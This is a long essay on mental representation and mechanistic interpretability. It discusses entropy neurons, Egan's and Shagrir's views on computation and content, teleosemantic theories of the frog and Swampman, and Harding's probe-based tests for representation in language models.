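The descriptions these methods produce depend on the tokeniser as well as the weights, so they are not intrinsic to the network, although the weights are. A row of the unembedding matrix is only a list of numbers. We know that a certain row belongs to "war" because of the tokeniser, a separate table that gives every token a number. Without this table, we could learn from vocabulary projection only that the component promotes, say, rows 4,312 and 9,077.

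Two networks could have the same weights but different tables, so that one outputs "war" where the other outputs "tulip". Promoting "war" is therefore not an intrinsic property of the weights by Lewis's test, because perfect duplicates can differ in it. Someone might try to rebuild a lost table by comparing the similarities among its rows with those in another model, but then the labels would come from the other model.

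Apart from skipping a list of faulty tokens, ROTATE could find all of its channels without the table that matches rows of the matrix to tokens. It finds them using the kurtosis of a neuron's scores, which stays the same if we reorder the rows, just as a component's profile stays the same if we shuffle its activations. ROTATE could separate a neuron's weights into a channel for war and a channel for tulips, but we would need the table to tell which was which.

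If we also count the tokeniser as part of the system, it is an intrinsic fact that the component promotes the letters *w*, *a*, *r*. But nothing about those letters makes them stand for armed conflict, and in German they spell the word for "was". If the component also promotes "battle" and "soldiers", we can be confident that the word is English, but only because we already know English. The language model that writes the description knows English too, so going from the letters to their meaning depends on facts about human languages that are in neither the weights nor the tokeniser.

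### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons barely change which tokens the model ranks as most likely, but strongly change how much probability it gives them. Gurnee and colleagues noticed one in the last layer of a GPT2 model. Its weights were among the largest in the model, yet its effect on the logits varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. Training penalises large weights, so if the neuron were useless, its weights should have shrunk. The researchers called it an entropy neuron because entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

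*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how entropy neurons act. The unembedding maps certain directions in the model's state to nearly zero (about a dozen of 768 in GPT-2 Small), and entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. This makes the state larger with little direct effect on the logits. But LayerNorm divides the whole state by its standard deviation before the unembedding, so making the state larger in this way shrinks everything else in it, including the parts that determine the logits.

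Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The order of the tokens is the same, but the model is less confident.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's prediction error, then repeated this with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. For 100 random neurons the two results were about the same, but for six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides further evidence from a GPT-2 model modified to work without LayerNorm, in which the same neurons were still present but no longer had any effect. Vocabulary projection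 would not have revealed these effects, because it shows only a neuron's direct effect on the logits.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which adjust confidence differently, by raising or lowering each logit according to how common the token is in general. When the context provides little information about the next token, predicting common tokens is a sensible default, and these neurons move the model's predictions towards or away from it.

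Entropy neurons probably do more than adjust confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that made a false statement, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and then began the same sentence again. The model could complete it with the false answer or with what it had learned in training. Models copied the false answer slightly more often when the researchers fixed the entropy neurons at their average activation. Among prompts for which Phi-1.5 had originally given neither answer, 2.5% switched to the false one, compared with 0.3% when the researchers fixed random neurons instead. For prompts that the model had originally answered from its training, the figures were 0.4% and 0.2%. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's most likely token, and adjusting confidence by shrinking all the logits equally cannot change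 which token that is. The switches must therefore come from the neurons' slight effects on the order of the tokens.

### Does a confidence neuron need a referent?

An entropy neuron's main effect is well described as "reducing the differences between all the logits when active". This description mentions no word, object or topic, and it is intrinsic to the network. We can find these neurons without the tokeniser's table, by looking for large weights that point in directions the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The description of a token frequency neuron also names no particular object, but it isn't intrinsic to the network, because it depends on how often people use each word.

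Gurnee and colleagues compare entropy neurons to motor neurons, which make muscles contract. They say that entropy neurons are better understood as carrying out an action than as representing something. They group them with neurons that switch off attention heads, the parts of the model that bring in information from earlier tokens.

One objection is that whatever makes the neuron active could be its content. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. The model becomes very confident during the copy because it can predict each token from the first occurrence. One entropy neuron becomes much more active there, and when the researchers held its activation at the earlier average, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition made the neuron less active. Stolfo and colleagues regard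 this as preliminary evidence that entropy neurons respond to an internal signal of repetition.

The neuron carries information about whether the text is repeating itself, but it may or may not represent that fact. A volume control that someone turns down during every advertisement also carries information about advertisements without representing them. In the strict sense philosophers use, the neuron represents repetition only if carrying that information is part of its function. The evidence so far fits equally well with a neuron whose only function is to lower confidence when the model is likely to be overconfident.

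A neuron can affect confidence without carrying information about it, and the reverse is also possible. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "value neurons" whose activations, before the model has written any of its answer, help to predict whether the answer will be right. On average, they predicted this better than the model's stated confidence or the probability of its next token. If a value neuron is very active and the model then fails, it seems natural to say that the neuron misrepresented something. An entropy neuron that lowers the model's confidence in a correct answer makes the prediction worse, but it doesn't misrepresent anything. So a value neuron is a much better candidate for having a referent. A description of it would have to mention the model's chances of success, which depend on what the right answer is, and that is usually a fact about the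 world outside the network.

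## Whether the computed function suffices without naming its objects

An entropy neuron is easy to describe without mentioning objects because it acts on the network's own logits. A component that helps an animal see its surroundings is harder to describe this way. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that even such a component is best described mathematically, and that we add words like "edge" for our convenience. Her main example is an edge detector that the neuroscientist David Marr described in *Vision* (1982).

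### Marr's edge detector

The input is a grid of numbers, *I*(*x*, *y*), that give the light intensity at each point of the retinal image. The detector blurs the grid by replacing each number with a weighted average of the numbers around it. The weights follow a bell-shaped curve called a Gaussian, *G*. It then applies the Laplacian, ∇², which adds the second derivatives in the two directions. A first derivative measures how quickly intensity changes from point to point, and a second derivative measures how quickly that rate is itself changing. Marr wrote the whole operation as

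∇²*G* ∗ *I*(*x*, *y*),

where ∗ means that the same weighting applies at every point.

Suppose one row of the image has the intensities 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. A simple blur, which takes half of each value and a quarter of each neighbour's, gives 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50. The differences between successive values are 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0, and the differences between those are 10, 10, −10 and −10. The sign changes where the blurred intensity rises most steeply, between the third and fourth points. Marr called such a place a zero-crossing and used it to mark a sharp change in the image.

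A sharp change in the image can come from a change in depth, surface angle, lighting, or how much light the surface reflects, so it may not mark the edge of an object. Marr used names like "edge" and "bar" for structures built early in visual processing, but Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, points out that he warned against reading them as names for things in the scene. Marr accepted the formula as an adequate description of what the retina does, while admitting that the retina does much else and that he was taking "an unashamedly information-processing point of view".

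### Egan's distinction between theory and gloss

In *How to think about mental content*, Egan (2014) separates two kinds of content. Mathematical content is the numbers or vectors that a mechanism's states stand for when we describe the mechanism as computing a function. Cognitive content is the things in the world that scientists say the states represent, such as edges. Egan places mathematical content in what she calls the theory proper and cognitive content in an "intentional gloss", an informal commentary that connects the theory to the ability we wanted to explain.

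One reason is that the mathematical description applies more widely. The same filter would compute the same function inside an ear, or in a world where light behaved differently. In another of Egan's examples, a model of reaching, the brain subtracts the hand's position from that of a target, such as a cup, to get the required movement. A sailor who knows the way from his home port to his ship, and from the port to some buried treasure, can find his course by the same vector subtraction. The description "locating a cup" would fit only the reaching example.

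Knowing the mathematical function a network computes also helps explain its behaviour. *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (Egan, 2017) discusses how people hold their eyes still for 20 seconds or more in complete darkness. In one model, a network in the brainstem receives brief signals about eye velocity and keeps a running total, which gives the eye's current position. If the signals are 3, 2 and −1, the total is 4. Recognising this as integration lets us make sense of the network's inputs and outputs and predict its output for untested inputs.

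But the formula alone cannot explain how the edge detector helps anyone see. Egan explains this by adding facts about the animal's normal environment, which she calls the ecological component in her *Brains Blog* precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*. In our world, when sharp intensity changes appear in the same place at several levels of blur, the cause is usually a physical boundary. Similarly, Shimon Ullman proposed that the visual system works out the shape of a moving object from three views of four points on it. The calculation assumes the object is rigid, and it succeeds because most objects are.

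Egan's theory mentions objects, because she counts the correlation between certain states and boundaries as part of the theory proper and uses it to explain why the animal succeeds. She leaves out only the further claim that the states represent boundaries. So even for Egan, the computed function does not suffice to explain vision, and her position is much easier to defend than one that mentions nothing outside the head.

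The gloss is still useful, particularly for describing mistakes. In dim light, a shadow might put the visual system into a state that an object's edge normally causes. The mechanism has computed its usual function correctly and has failed only at the task of seeing what is there. We describe that failure by saying it misrepresented a shadow as an edge.

Noam Chomsky goes further and denies that the theory has any use for content. For him, "representation of an edge" is just a convenient way to sort internal states by their role in processing. Egan objects that an intelligent system has many kinds of internal states, and not all of them can be representations. She also thinks that when we describe something as computing a function, we already treat its inputs and outputs as standing for the function's arguments and values.

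### Visua on two planets

Egan uses the parable of Visua to argue that cognitive content can vary while the mechanism stays the same. Visua works out depth from the small differences between the images in the two eyes. On Earth its states vary with the edges of objects, and the textbook describes it as representing edges. Twin Visua is a physical duplicate on another planet, where light behaves differently. Its states vary with shadows instead, but tracking shadows also helps the creature see its surroundings. Both mechanisms compute the same functions by the same steps in the same neural hardware.

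A publisher wants one textbook for both planets. The author can't write "edge" or "shadow", because each is wrong on one of the planets, so he invents "edgedow", which covers both. The new edition sells badly on Earth, where readers have to consult an appendix to learn how edgedows relate to the edges they were curious about. The publisher drops plans for a further edition covering all possible planets and instead prints the mathematical theory with a separate commentary for each planet.

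The choice between "edge" and "edgedow" therefore depends partly on the readers. Egan concludes that a science of vision meant for every environment would probably not assign anything resembling ordinary content. But a version for one environment still has to explain how the creatures there manage to see, which requires local facts about edges or shadows.

### Burge's and Segal's readings of Marr

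Tyler Burge drew the opposite lesson from Marr in 1986, concluding that Marr's theory classifies visual states partly by what they represent in the animal's normal surroundings. Morton reports in *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success* that Burge's argument starts from Marr's use of regularities in the physical environment to explain how the visual system works out the shapes and positions of objects from the image. Gabriel Segal agreed that Marr's theory classifies states by their content, but held that this content is narrow, meaning that physical duplicates must share it.

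The three readings classify the states of the displaced mechanism differently:

| Reading | Visua's content on Earth | Twin Visua's content | Same kind of state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burge | Edges | Shadows | No |
| Segal | A narrow content | The same narrow content | Yes |
| Egan | Mathematical, with "edge" as a gloss | The same mathematics, with "shadow" as a gloss | Yes |

None of these readings predicts a difference in behaviour. Both mechanisms produce the same output for the same pattern of light on the retina, so no test on the mechanisms alone could settle the dispute. The readings differ over what counts as a mistake. If someone moved Visua itself to the other planet, Burge would presumably say that it still represented edges, at least at first, and that its responses to shadows were errors. On Segal's reading, the move would not change the content. If that content were something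 like "edge or shadow", the responses to shadows would be correct, but so would Visua's response to a misleading shadow on Earth, which we would ordinarily call a mistake.

Egan argues that even "edgedow" is not narrow. A third planet might have a duplicate whose states varied with neither edges nor shadows, so the word would not apply there. We could broaden the content again for each new planet, but the result would soon have little to do with seeing. Egan also finds no reason in Marr's work to say that the early structures represent features of the image merely because the structures vary with those features.

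In her answer to Burge, saying that the visual system "assumes" objects are rigid means that its mechanism gets the right answer if they are. The same mechanism could exist in a world where objects were soft like jelly, though it would usually fail there and the organism might not survive long. Marr needed to know about the environment to discover what the mechanism computes, but it doesn't follow that the environment determines which mechanism it is.

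Orlandi (2026), in a review of *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that this begs the question. An auditory system could perhaps compute the same function as Marr's filter, but the dispute is about whether its states would be of the same kind as the visual ones. The same barometer can be an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. The objection has force because the parable shows only that we can usefully classify mechanisms without their cognitive content, as engineers do whenever they reuse a part. It does not show that this is the only scientific classification, or the right one for every purpose.

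### One device, two logic gates

All of this assumes that we can say which function a mechanism computes. Shagrir argues in *Content, Computation and Externalism* that we sometimes can't do so from the mechanism alone. His example is an electronic device with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) or high (above 5 volts). The output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and middle otherwise.

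To describe this as a logic gate, which works with only 0 and 1, we have to group the middle level with one of the others:

| Inputs | Output | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
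| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The output in the third column is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. The output in the fourth column is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the device is an OR gate. Both columns describe the device correctly, and the voltages give no reason to prefer either grouping.

Even an ordinary gate with two levels has a version of this problem. Suppose the output is high when either input is high. If high means 1, this is an OR gate. If low means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. Here the grouping is fixed and only the labels change. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that philosophers have conflated two distinct phenomena under one name.

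Shagrir concludes that the content of a system's states determines which structure a theory of the system's ability describes. Such a theory describes only the structure that underlies the ability and ignores any others the system has. The physical facts inside the system support several structures, so something else must pick one out, and he argues by elimination that it is content. Suppose a neuron's output ranges from 0 to 10 millivolts. If outputs below 5 correspond to green objects and outputs above 5 to red ones, then the range should be divided at 5.

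Shagrir adds that if the neuron responded to round and rectangular objects instead, divided at the same point, the computation would be the same. The computation depends on which states go with the same class of things, whatever those things are. So even if content helps to determine the function, we could state the function without naming green, red or any other property.

### Surroundings, purpose or a neutral description

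A device's immediate physical surroundings, such as the voltage at which a motor starts, may instead determine which function it computes, without any appeal to content. Suppose the three-level device drives a robot arm. If the motor starts only above 5 volts, the arm moves only when both inputs are high, and AND describes what the device contributes. If the motor starts at 2.5 volts, a single middle or high input is enough, and OR describes it better.

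*On Egan's Conception of Computation*, by Shagrir, describes an ordinary two-level gate connected to pressure sensors and an arm in two ways. In the first arrangement, touching either sensor moves the arm. In the second, a touch sends a low voltage instead of a high one, so both sensors must be touched to move the arm. Shagrir holds that the gate computes OR in the first case and AND in the second because of what the voltages represent. Egan's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* answers that the cases differ in which voltages reach the gate. That is a causal difference, and once we have specified how the gate behaves at each voltage, we don't need content to determine anything further.

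She seems to be right about the arm, since we can explain every movement from the wiring without deciding what any voltage represents. But this answer weakens the idea that a computational description concerns only the mechanism. In 1992 Egan argued that physical duplicates must also be computational duplicates. Here the two gates are physical duplicates, but the wiring around them makes one an OR gate and the other an AND gate, so strictly they share only the full table of voltages.

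The device's surroundings may not determine which grouping is right either. Shagrir pointed out that the inputs and outputs of a whole system often vary continuously, so they fit several groupings equally well. For example, the device might drive a fan that is off at low voltage, slow at middle voltage and fast at high voltage, so that the fan's behaviour has the same three levels as the device.

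To settle which function a device computes, some philosophers appeal to its teleological function, meaning what it is for, as the heart is for pumping blood. Suppose one workshop installs the fan to stir the air whenever either of two rooms gets warm. The slow setting is enough for that, so it counts as on and the device computes OR. A second workshop installs the same fan to clear fumes, which only the fast setting can do, so slow counts as off and the device computes AND. In an animal, evolution would supply the purpose instead of an installer. This answer depends on facts well outside the device, but it need not treat any state as a representation, since fans and hearts have purposes without representing anything.

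The remaining option is to choose neither AND nor OR. On a neutral mechanistic view, the device does what the table's first two columns describe, and "AND" and "OR" are labels that we add. This is the only answer that relies solely on facts about the device itself. The first of Shagrir's two objections is that this view would classify too finely. Suppose Mary and Paul compute depth in the same way, but one of Mary's neurons has a third level that makes no difference to the task. A description that included every structure would put their visual systems in different categories, but a science of vision needs to generalise over both.

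His second objection is to Egan. If the theory does not distinguish AND from OR, then logical values such as true and false are not part of it, and mathematical content becomes a gloss, just as "edge" did. Egan may be able to accept some of this. She writes in her precis that there is little point in asking whether neural structures "really represent specific vectors", and that the mathematics is justified by how well it captures the causal organisation. But then only the causal organisation is independent of our purposes and the surroundings, and the choice of mathematical function already involves some interpretation.

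### Matthen's spheres

Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, accepts Egan's distinction between the two kinds of content but thinks that cognitive content explains too much to be a gloss. Suppose the visual system computes a pattern, C, when someone looks at a sphere. A lighting effect could produce C without a sphere, but a person reaching for the thing would still cup their hands, and would expect it to roll if it seemed to be on a slope. Matthen explains these responses by saying that the person takes it to be a sphere. If children everywhere develop them without much experience of spheres, the link from C to spheres is innate, and is therefore a fact about the visual system rather than a description that scientists find convenient.

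Matthen compares the two kinds of content to two questions about bird migration that a biologist wants answered: how birds navigate, and why migrating helped their ancestors. Likewise, computing C is how we identify spheres, and the usefulness of detecting spheres is why we compute C. He regards the boundary of the "theory proper" as artificial, because scientists who study perception want to know how it works in an environment.

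Egan (2014), in *Explaining representation*, replied to the published version of Matthen's criticism. She agrees that the environment matters for working out what the system computes and for explaining why the computation is useful. But she thinks Matthen has not given an argument for including the environment in the definition of the system. To do so, he would have to examine real models and show how they would classify the same states in other circumstances. Matthen had also objected that neural networks are too "jittery" to compute an exact function like Marr's. Egan answers that hand calculators are noisy too, and that any physical system computes a function only under idealisation.

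Egan's approach can adequately explain the cupped hands. C triggers a certain grip, and the grip usually works because most things that produce C are spheres. The expectation that the thing will roll is harder to explain without saying that the person took it for a sphere, because the expectation draws on what the person has learned about spheres in other ways, such as by touch. But taking the thing for a sphere is a belief of the whole person, and Egan's claim is about the unconscious states that come before it. She does not deny that perceptual experience is representational. Matthen's example supports the view that explaining beliefs and expectations requires naming objects, but it leaves open whether explaining an early filter does too.

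### Finding the states in the first place

In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies question whether scientists could even identify the vehicles without assigning them content. They describe how neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with something in the experiment, such as the appearance of a cue, provisionally treat it as representing that thing, and then revise both the proposed content and the choice of vehicle, perhaps moving from a single cell to a population. If content guides the search at every stage, it seems arbitrary to exclude it from the theory.

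Egan, in her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, argues that the relation between the neural activity and the cue is objective, usually causal, and an essential part of the theory. Calling the activity a representation of the cue may help researchers form hypotheses, but in her view this does not make the content essential to what they discovered. Her distinction between correlation and content is fair, although it again leaves the cue in the theory. Finding vehicles also does not always depend on content, since a sparse autoencoder produces candidate vehicles before anyone has proposed contents for them.

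### Face cells with the same function

The most direct challenge to Egan is a case in which scientists distinguish two kinds of cell by what the cells represent, even though both kinds compute the same function. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, finds such a case in a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. To get the shape numbers, they marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and calculated which combinations of landmarks varied most.

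Each cell has its own list of 50 numbers, called its axis, which the researchers estimated from the cell's average response to many generated faces. The cell's response depends on the dot product of its axis and the list of numbers describing the face, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. According to Chang and Tsao, the difference is in the axes and "not in the coding scheme". Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguished the two types by content, because the mathematics is the same for both.

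Whether two cells compute the same function depends on what we mean by "the same". Suppose a face is described by two numbers, a shape value of 3 and an appearance value of 5. A cell with the axis (2, 0) gives 2 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 6, and a cell with the axis (0, 2) gives 10. Both compute a dot product, but the first cell outputs twice the first number and the other outputs twice the second, so they compute different functions of the same input. Egan could distinguish the cells on those grounds without mentioning shape or appearance.

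Heemskerk anticipates this reply. He grants that the axes might count as part of a more detailed mathematical description, but objects that no mathematical principle determines the numbers in them. Those numbers come from the cells' responses to features of real faces, and without the features, we have two arbitrary lists and no idea what either cell contributes to recognising a face. The mathematics can establish that the cells differ, but he is right that we need to know what the first and second numbers measure before we can say that one cell deals with shape. Egan, however, would put that information in the ecological component.

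Heemskerk thinks the ecological component is too permissive to do this. Faces normally come with hands, so a cell that responds to faces also correlates with hands, even though hands have nothing to do with how the cell helps to recognise a face. He proposes two restrictions: the system must be able to detect the feature, and later parts of the brain must be able to recover information about it from the cell. The second matters because researchers can often extract more from a recording than the brain can. In one study he cites, only some of the information the experimenters could decode was related to behaviour. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the faces the monkeys saw from about 200 cells, but Heemskerk acknowledges that further testing is needed to show whether the brain reads the cells in the same way.

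He argues that content is essential by imagining that the cells come to carry information about a sound instead of a shape. The monkey then either can no longer recognise faces or recognises them by a different method, so the change in content changes the system. But he also supposes that earlier receptors are sensitive to the sound and that later areas can decode it, so this is not clearly a case like Visua's, in which the mechanism stays the same and only the world differs. If the cells performed the same operations on the same incoming signals, Egan could still say that their function had not changed.

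Heemskerk's proposal is more persuasive as an account of which contents are worth attributing. It also leads him to agree with Egan that the most obvious claim, that these cells represent faces, is merely a gloss. Chang and Tsao defined "shape" precisely enough to vary it in an experiment, but they gave no such definition of "face", and Heemskerk sees no sign that the cells encode faces as such. He instead defends the claim that they represent a particular arrangement of landmarks, which a mannequin could have as well as a monkey.

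## What fixes which object a component represents

A cell that responds to the arrangement of landmarks in a monkey's face also responds to a mannequin with the same arrangement. If we describe the cell by naming an object, we have to decide whether the cell also represents the mannequin or misrepresents it as a face. We can't decide this from a record of when the cell responds, because the record fits both descriptions.

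### The disjunction problem and the distance problem

Suppose a component in an image classifier is active on 100 test photographs, of which 95 show dogs and five show horses in bad light. If the component represents dogs, as seems natural to say, it is wrong five times. The description "dog, or horse in bad light" fits better because it covers all 100 activations. Whenever a component responds to the wrong thing, we can improve the fit by adding that thing to the description. So if a component represented whatever its activity correlated with best, it could never misrepresent anything. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the longer description joins its alternatives with "or".

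The distance problem is the question of which stage in a causal chain a component represents. When a camera photographs a cat, light reflected from the cat forms an image on the sensor, the sensor turns the image into pixels, and the pixels determine the component's activation. The activation correlates with every stage. Philosophers call the pixels proximal, because they are close to the system's input, and the cat distal.

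Choosing the best correlation would always favour the pixels. Mutual information, *I*(*X*; *Y*), measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. Let *W* be whether a cat is present, *X* the pixels and *A* the activation. If the cat affects the activation only through the pixels, then

*I*(*W*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *A*),

so the activation never carries more information about the cat than about the pixels. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, give an example from the visual cortex. A cell that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one might represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a small piece of texture. If representing is only carrying information, it plausibly represents all three.

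Philosophers usually discuss both problems using the example of the frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's visual system that respond to small, dark, moving objects. The cells became known as fly detectors because frogs snap at such objects, most of which are insects. But a frog will also snap at a small pellet moved past it. The cells might therefore represent flies, food, small dark moving things, or a dark spot moving across the retina. Near a pond these nearly always occur together, so the cells' activity correlates well with all of them.

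### Dretske on information and learning

Fred Dretske tried to explain content in terms of information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he held that a signal carries the information that a dog is present only if, given the signal and the background conditions, the probability of a dog is 1. The component in the classifier doesn't meet this condition, because only 95% of its activations are on dogs. It carries the information that there is a dog or a horse in bad light, so the strict definition again gives a disjunction as the content.

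Dretske's solution was to distinguish a learning period from what comes after. While someone is learning to recognise dogs, a teacher corrects mistakes until the person's internal state occurs only when a dog is present. From then on the state represents dogs, so if a horse in bad light produces it, that is an error. Fodor replied that a horse in bad light would also have produced the state during the learning period if the teacher had shown one. The learner therefore acquired a state that responds to dogs and also to horses in bad light, even though no such horse came up during learning.

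The end of the learning period is easier to identify in a network than in a person, because engineers usually stop changing the weights at a definite time. But Fodor's objection still applies. If the training set had no horses in bad light, training would not have stopped the component from responding to them.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske added that a state represents something when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that a system can acquire such a function only if it already has the right causal and functional organisation, which the theory leaves unexplained. This is a serious difficulty for explaining how the first representations arose, but it matters less for working out which of several contents a trained component has.

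Fodor himself proposed that errors depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. Horses in bad light activate the component only because dogs do, so if dogs stopped activating it, those horses would stop too. Dogs would still activate it even if the horses did not. This correctly implies that the component represents dogs, but it is hard to say why the dependence holds without already assuming that it does. The proposal also seems to favour proximal contents, because dogs activate the component only by producing certain patterns of pixels.

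### Functions, producers and consumers

Teleosemantic theories hold that what a state represents depends on its function. A state can misrepresent because it can fail to perform its function, as a heart does when it stops. These theories disagree mainly about which function determines what the state represents.

Ruth Millikan looks at the consumer, the mechanism that uses the signal. In the frog, the consumer is whatever aims and fires the tongue. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when they caught food, so on her theory the signal represents food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food. This also deals with the distance problem, because the ancestors benefited from the food they caught, not from the dark spot on the retina.

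Karen Neander looks at the producer, the visual mechanism that generates the signal. That mechanism can respond to size, darkness and motion but not to nutritional value, so on her theory the signal represents a small, dark, moving thing. The pellet is one of those, so the frog has represented it correctly and is merely unlucky. The frog would misrepresent something only if a part of it malfunctioned, for example if a damaged cell responded to a large stone. Neander adds that the mechanism responds to the spot on the retina as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse, so the signal does not represent the spot.

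Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine whether a frog's visual signal represents food or small dark moving things. In a pond where nearly all such things are food, selection for snapping at one has the same history as selection for snapping at the other. Millikan can reply that nutrition explains why the frogs survived, and Neander that size and motion explain what their eyes detected. Both explanations are correct, so more facts about the frogs' ancestors probably wouldn't settle which one fixes what the signal represents.

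On Millikan's approach, what a classifier's component represents depends on the training labels. The consumer is the rest of the network, and its output succeeded in training when it matched the label. If the training set had no horses in bad light, the component was useful because it responded to dogs, and responding to such a horse now is an error. If the training set did include such horses and the labellers mistook them for dogs, training rewarded the network for making the same mistake. The component might then represent whatever the labellers would call a dog. Two classifiers could therefore behave identically now even though their components represent different things.

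Nicholas Shea's theory, from *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is easier to apply to machines because it accepts learning and design as sources of function. He begins with a task function, an outcome that a system produces reliably and that some process such as evolution or learning has stabilised. A component represents a condition if it carries information about that condition and this directly helps explain how the system performs the task. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has learned to avoid cats. A component's correlation with cats explains why the robot doesn't hit them, while its correlation with certain pixels explains this only because those pixels usually come from cats. The cat is therefore a better candidate for what the component represents.

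The task function of a language model is less clear. Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that such models go through several kinds of training with different objectives, and that people often use them for tasks that no training objective specified. If a component is useful only for predicting text, it may represent how people use the word "Paris" rather than the city. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that later training, which rewards a model for things like accurate answers, can give it tasks that involve the world.

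### Swampman

Donald Davidson (1987) imagined a bolt of lightning that hits a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact physical copy of a person. The copy, Swampman, behaves exactly like the original but has never learned anything and has no ancestors. If history fixes content, none of his internal states represents anything, even when he appears to recognise an old friend. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject theories based on history.

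Shea accepts part of the conclusion. As Landau and Keren explain, he holds that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire it as Swampman interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback, and develops stable patterns of success and failure.

The corresponding case for a network is a random number generator that happens to produce the weights of a trained classifier. Copying a trained model's file is different, because the copy's weights result from training. Shea's reply works less well for the accidental network if nobody ever updates its weights, because it cannot learn from feedback. Its users could still provide a kind of selection by keeping the networks that work and deleting the rest. In any case, measuring or intervening on activations could not distinguish the accidental network from the trained one. We can therefore determine a network's content by experiment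 only if that content does not depend on the network's history, or if we already know the history.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding's aim is to turn what most of these theories have in common into tests. She treats a network as two parts. The upstream part turns an input into a list of activations, and the downstream part turns the activations into an output. The activations represent a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, if they meet three conditions:

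- **Information:** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** The network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input.

A researcher can test whether activations contain information about a property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. Subtracting the probe's average error on inputs it has not seen, measured in bits, from the uncertainty of the property gives a lower limit on that information. For example, a property that holds for exactly half the inputs has an uncertainty of 1 bit, so if the probe's error is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the property.

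To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher intervenes on the activations so that they carry less of that information but the same information about everything else, then checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about whether the subject is singular changes both to 50%, this supports the claim that the model was using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its answer may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

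The test for misrepresentation corrects the activations instead. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations to indicate a noun, with everything else unchanged, should raise the probability that BERT gives to "grammatical".

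*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), adopts these criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same information condition and related conditions on use, but omits the third criterion, misrepresentation, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. That may be a good reason not to require misrepresentation before calling something a representation. But we have to know which activations are errors to decide between "dog" and "dog, or horse in bad light", because the two contents differ only in which activations would be errors.

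### Removing one property without removing others

The hard part of the use test is keeping everything else the same. A common way of removing information is iterative null-space projection, which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove from the activations everything that this probe responds to. What remains lies in the probe's null space, the set of directions that make no difference to its prediction.
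3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to study relative clauses, such as "that the man holds" in "the keys that the man holds are old". They altered BERT's information about where such a clause begins and ends to test whether BERT uses it when choosing between a singular and a plural verb.

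Harding gives two reasons why this may not isolate the property of interest. The method removes only what linear probes can detect, so a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property. Removing one property can also disturb another whose probe uses some of the same directions.

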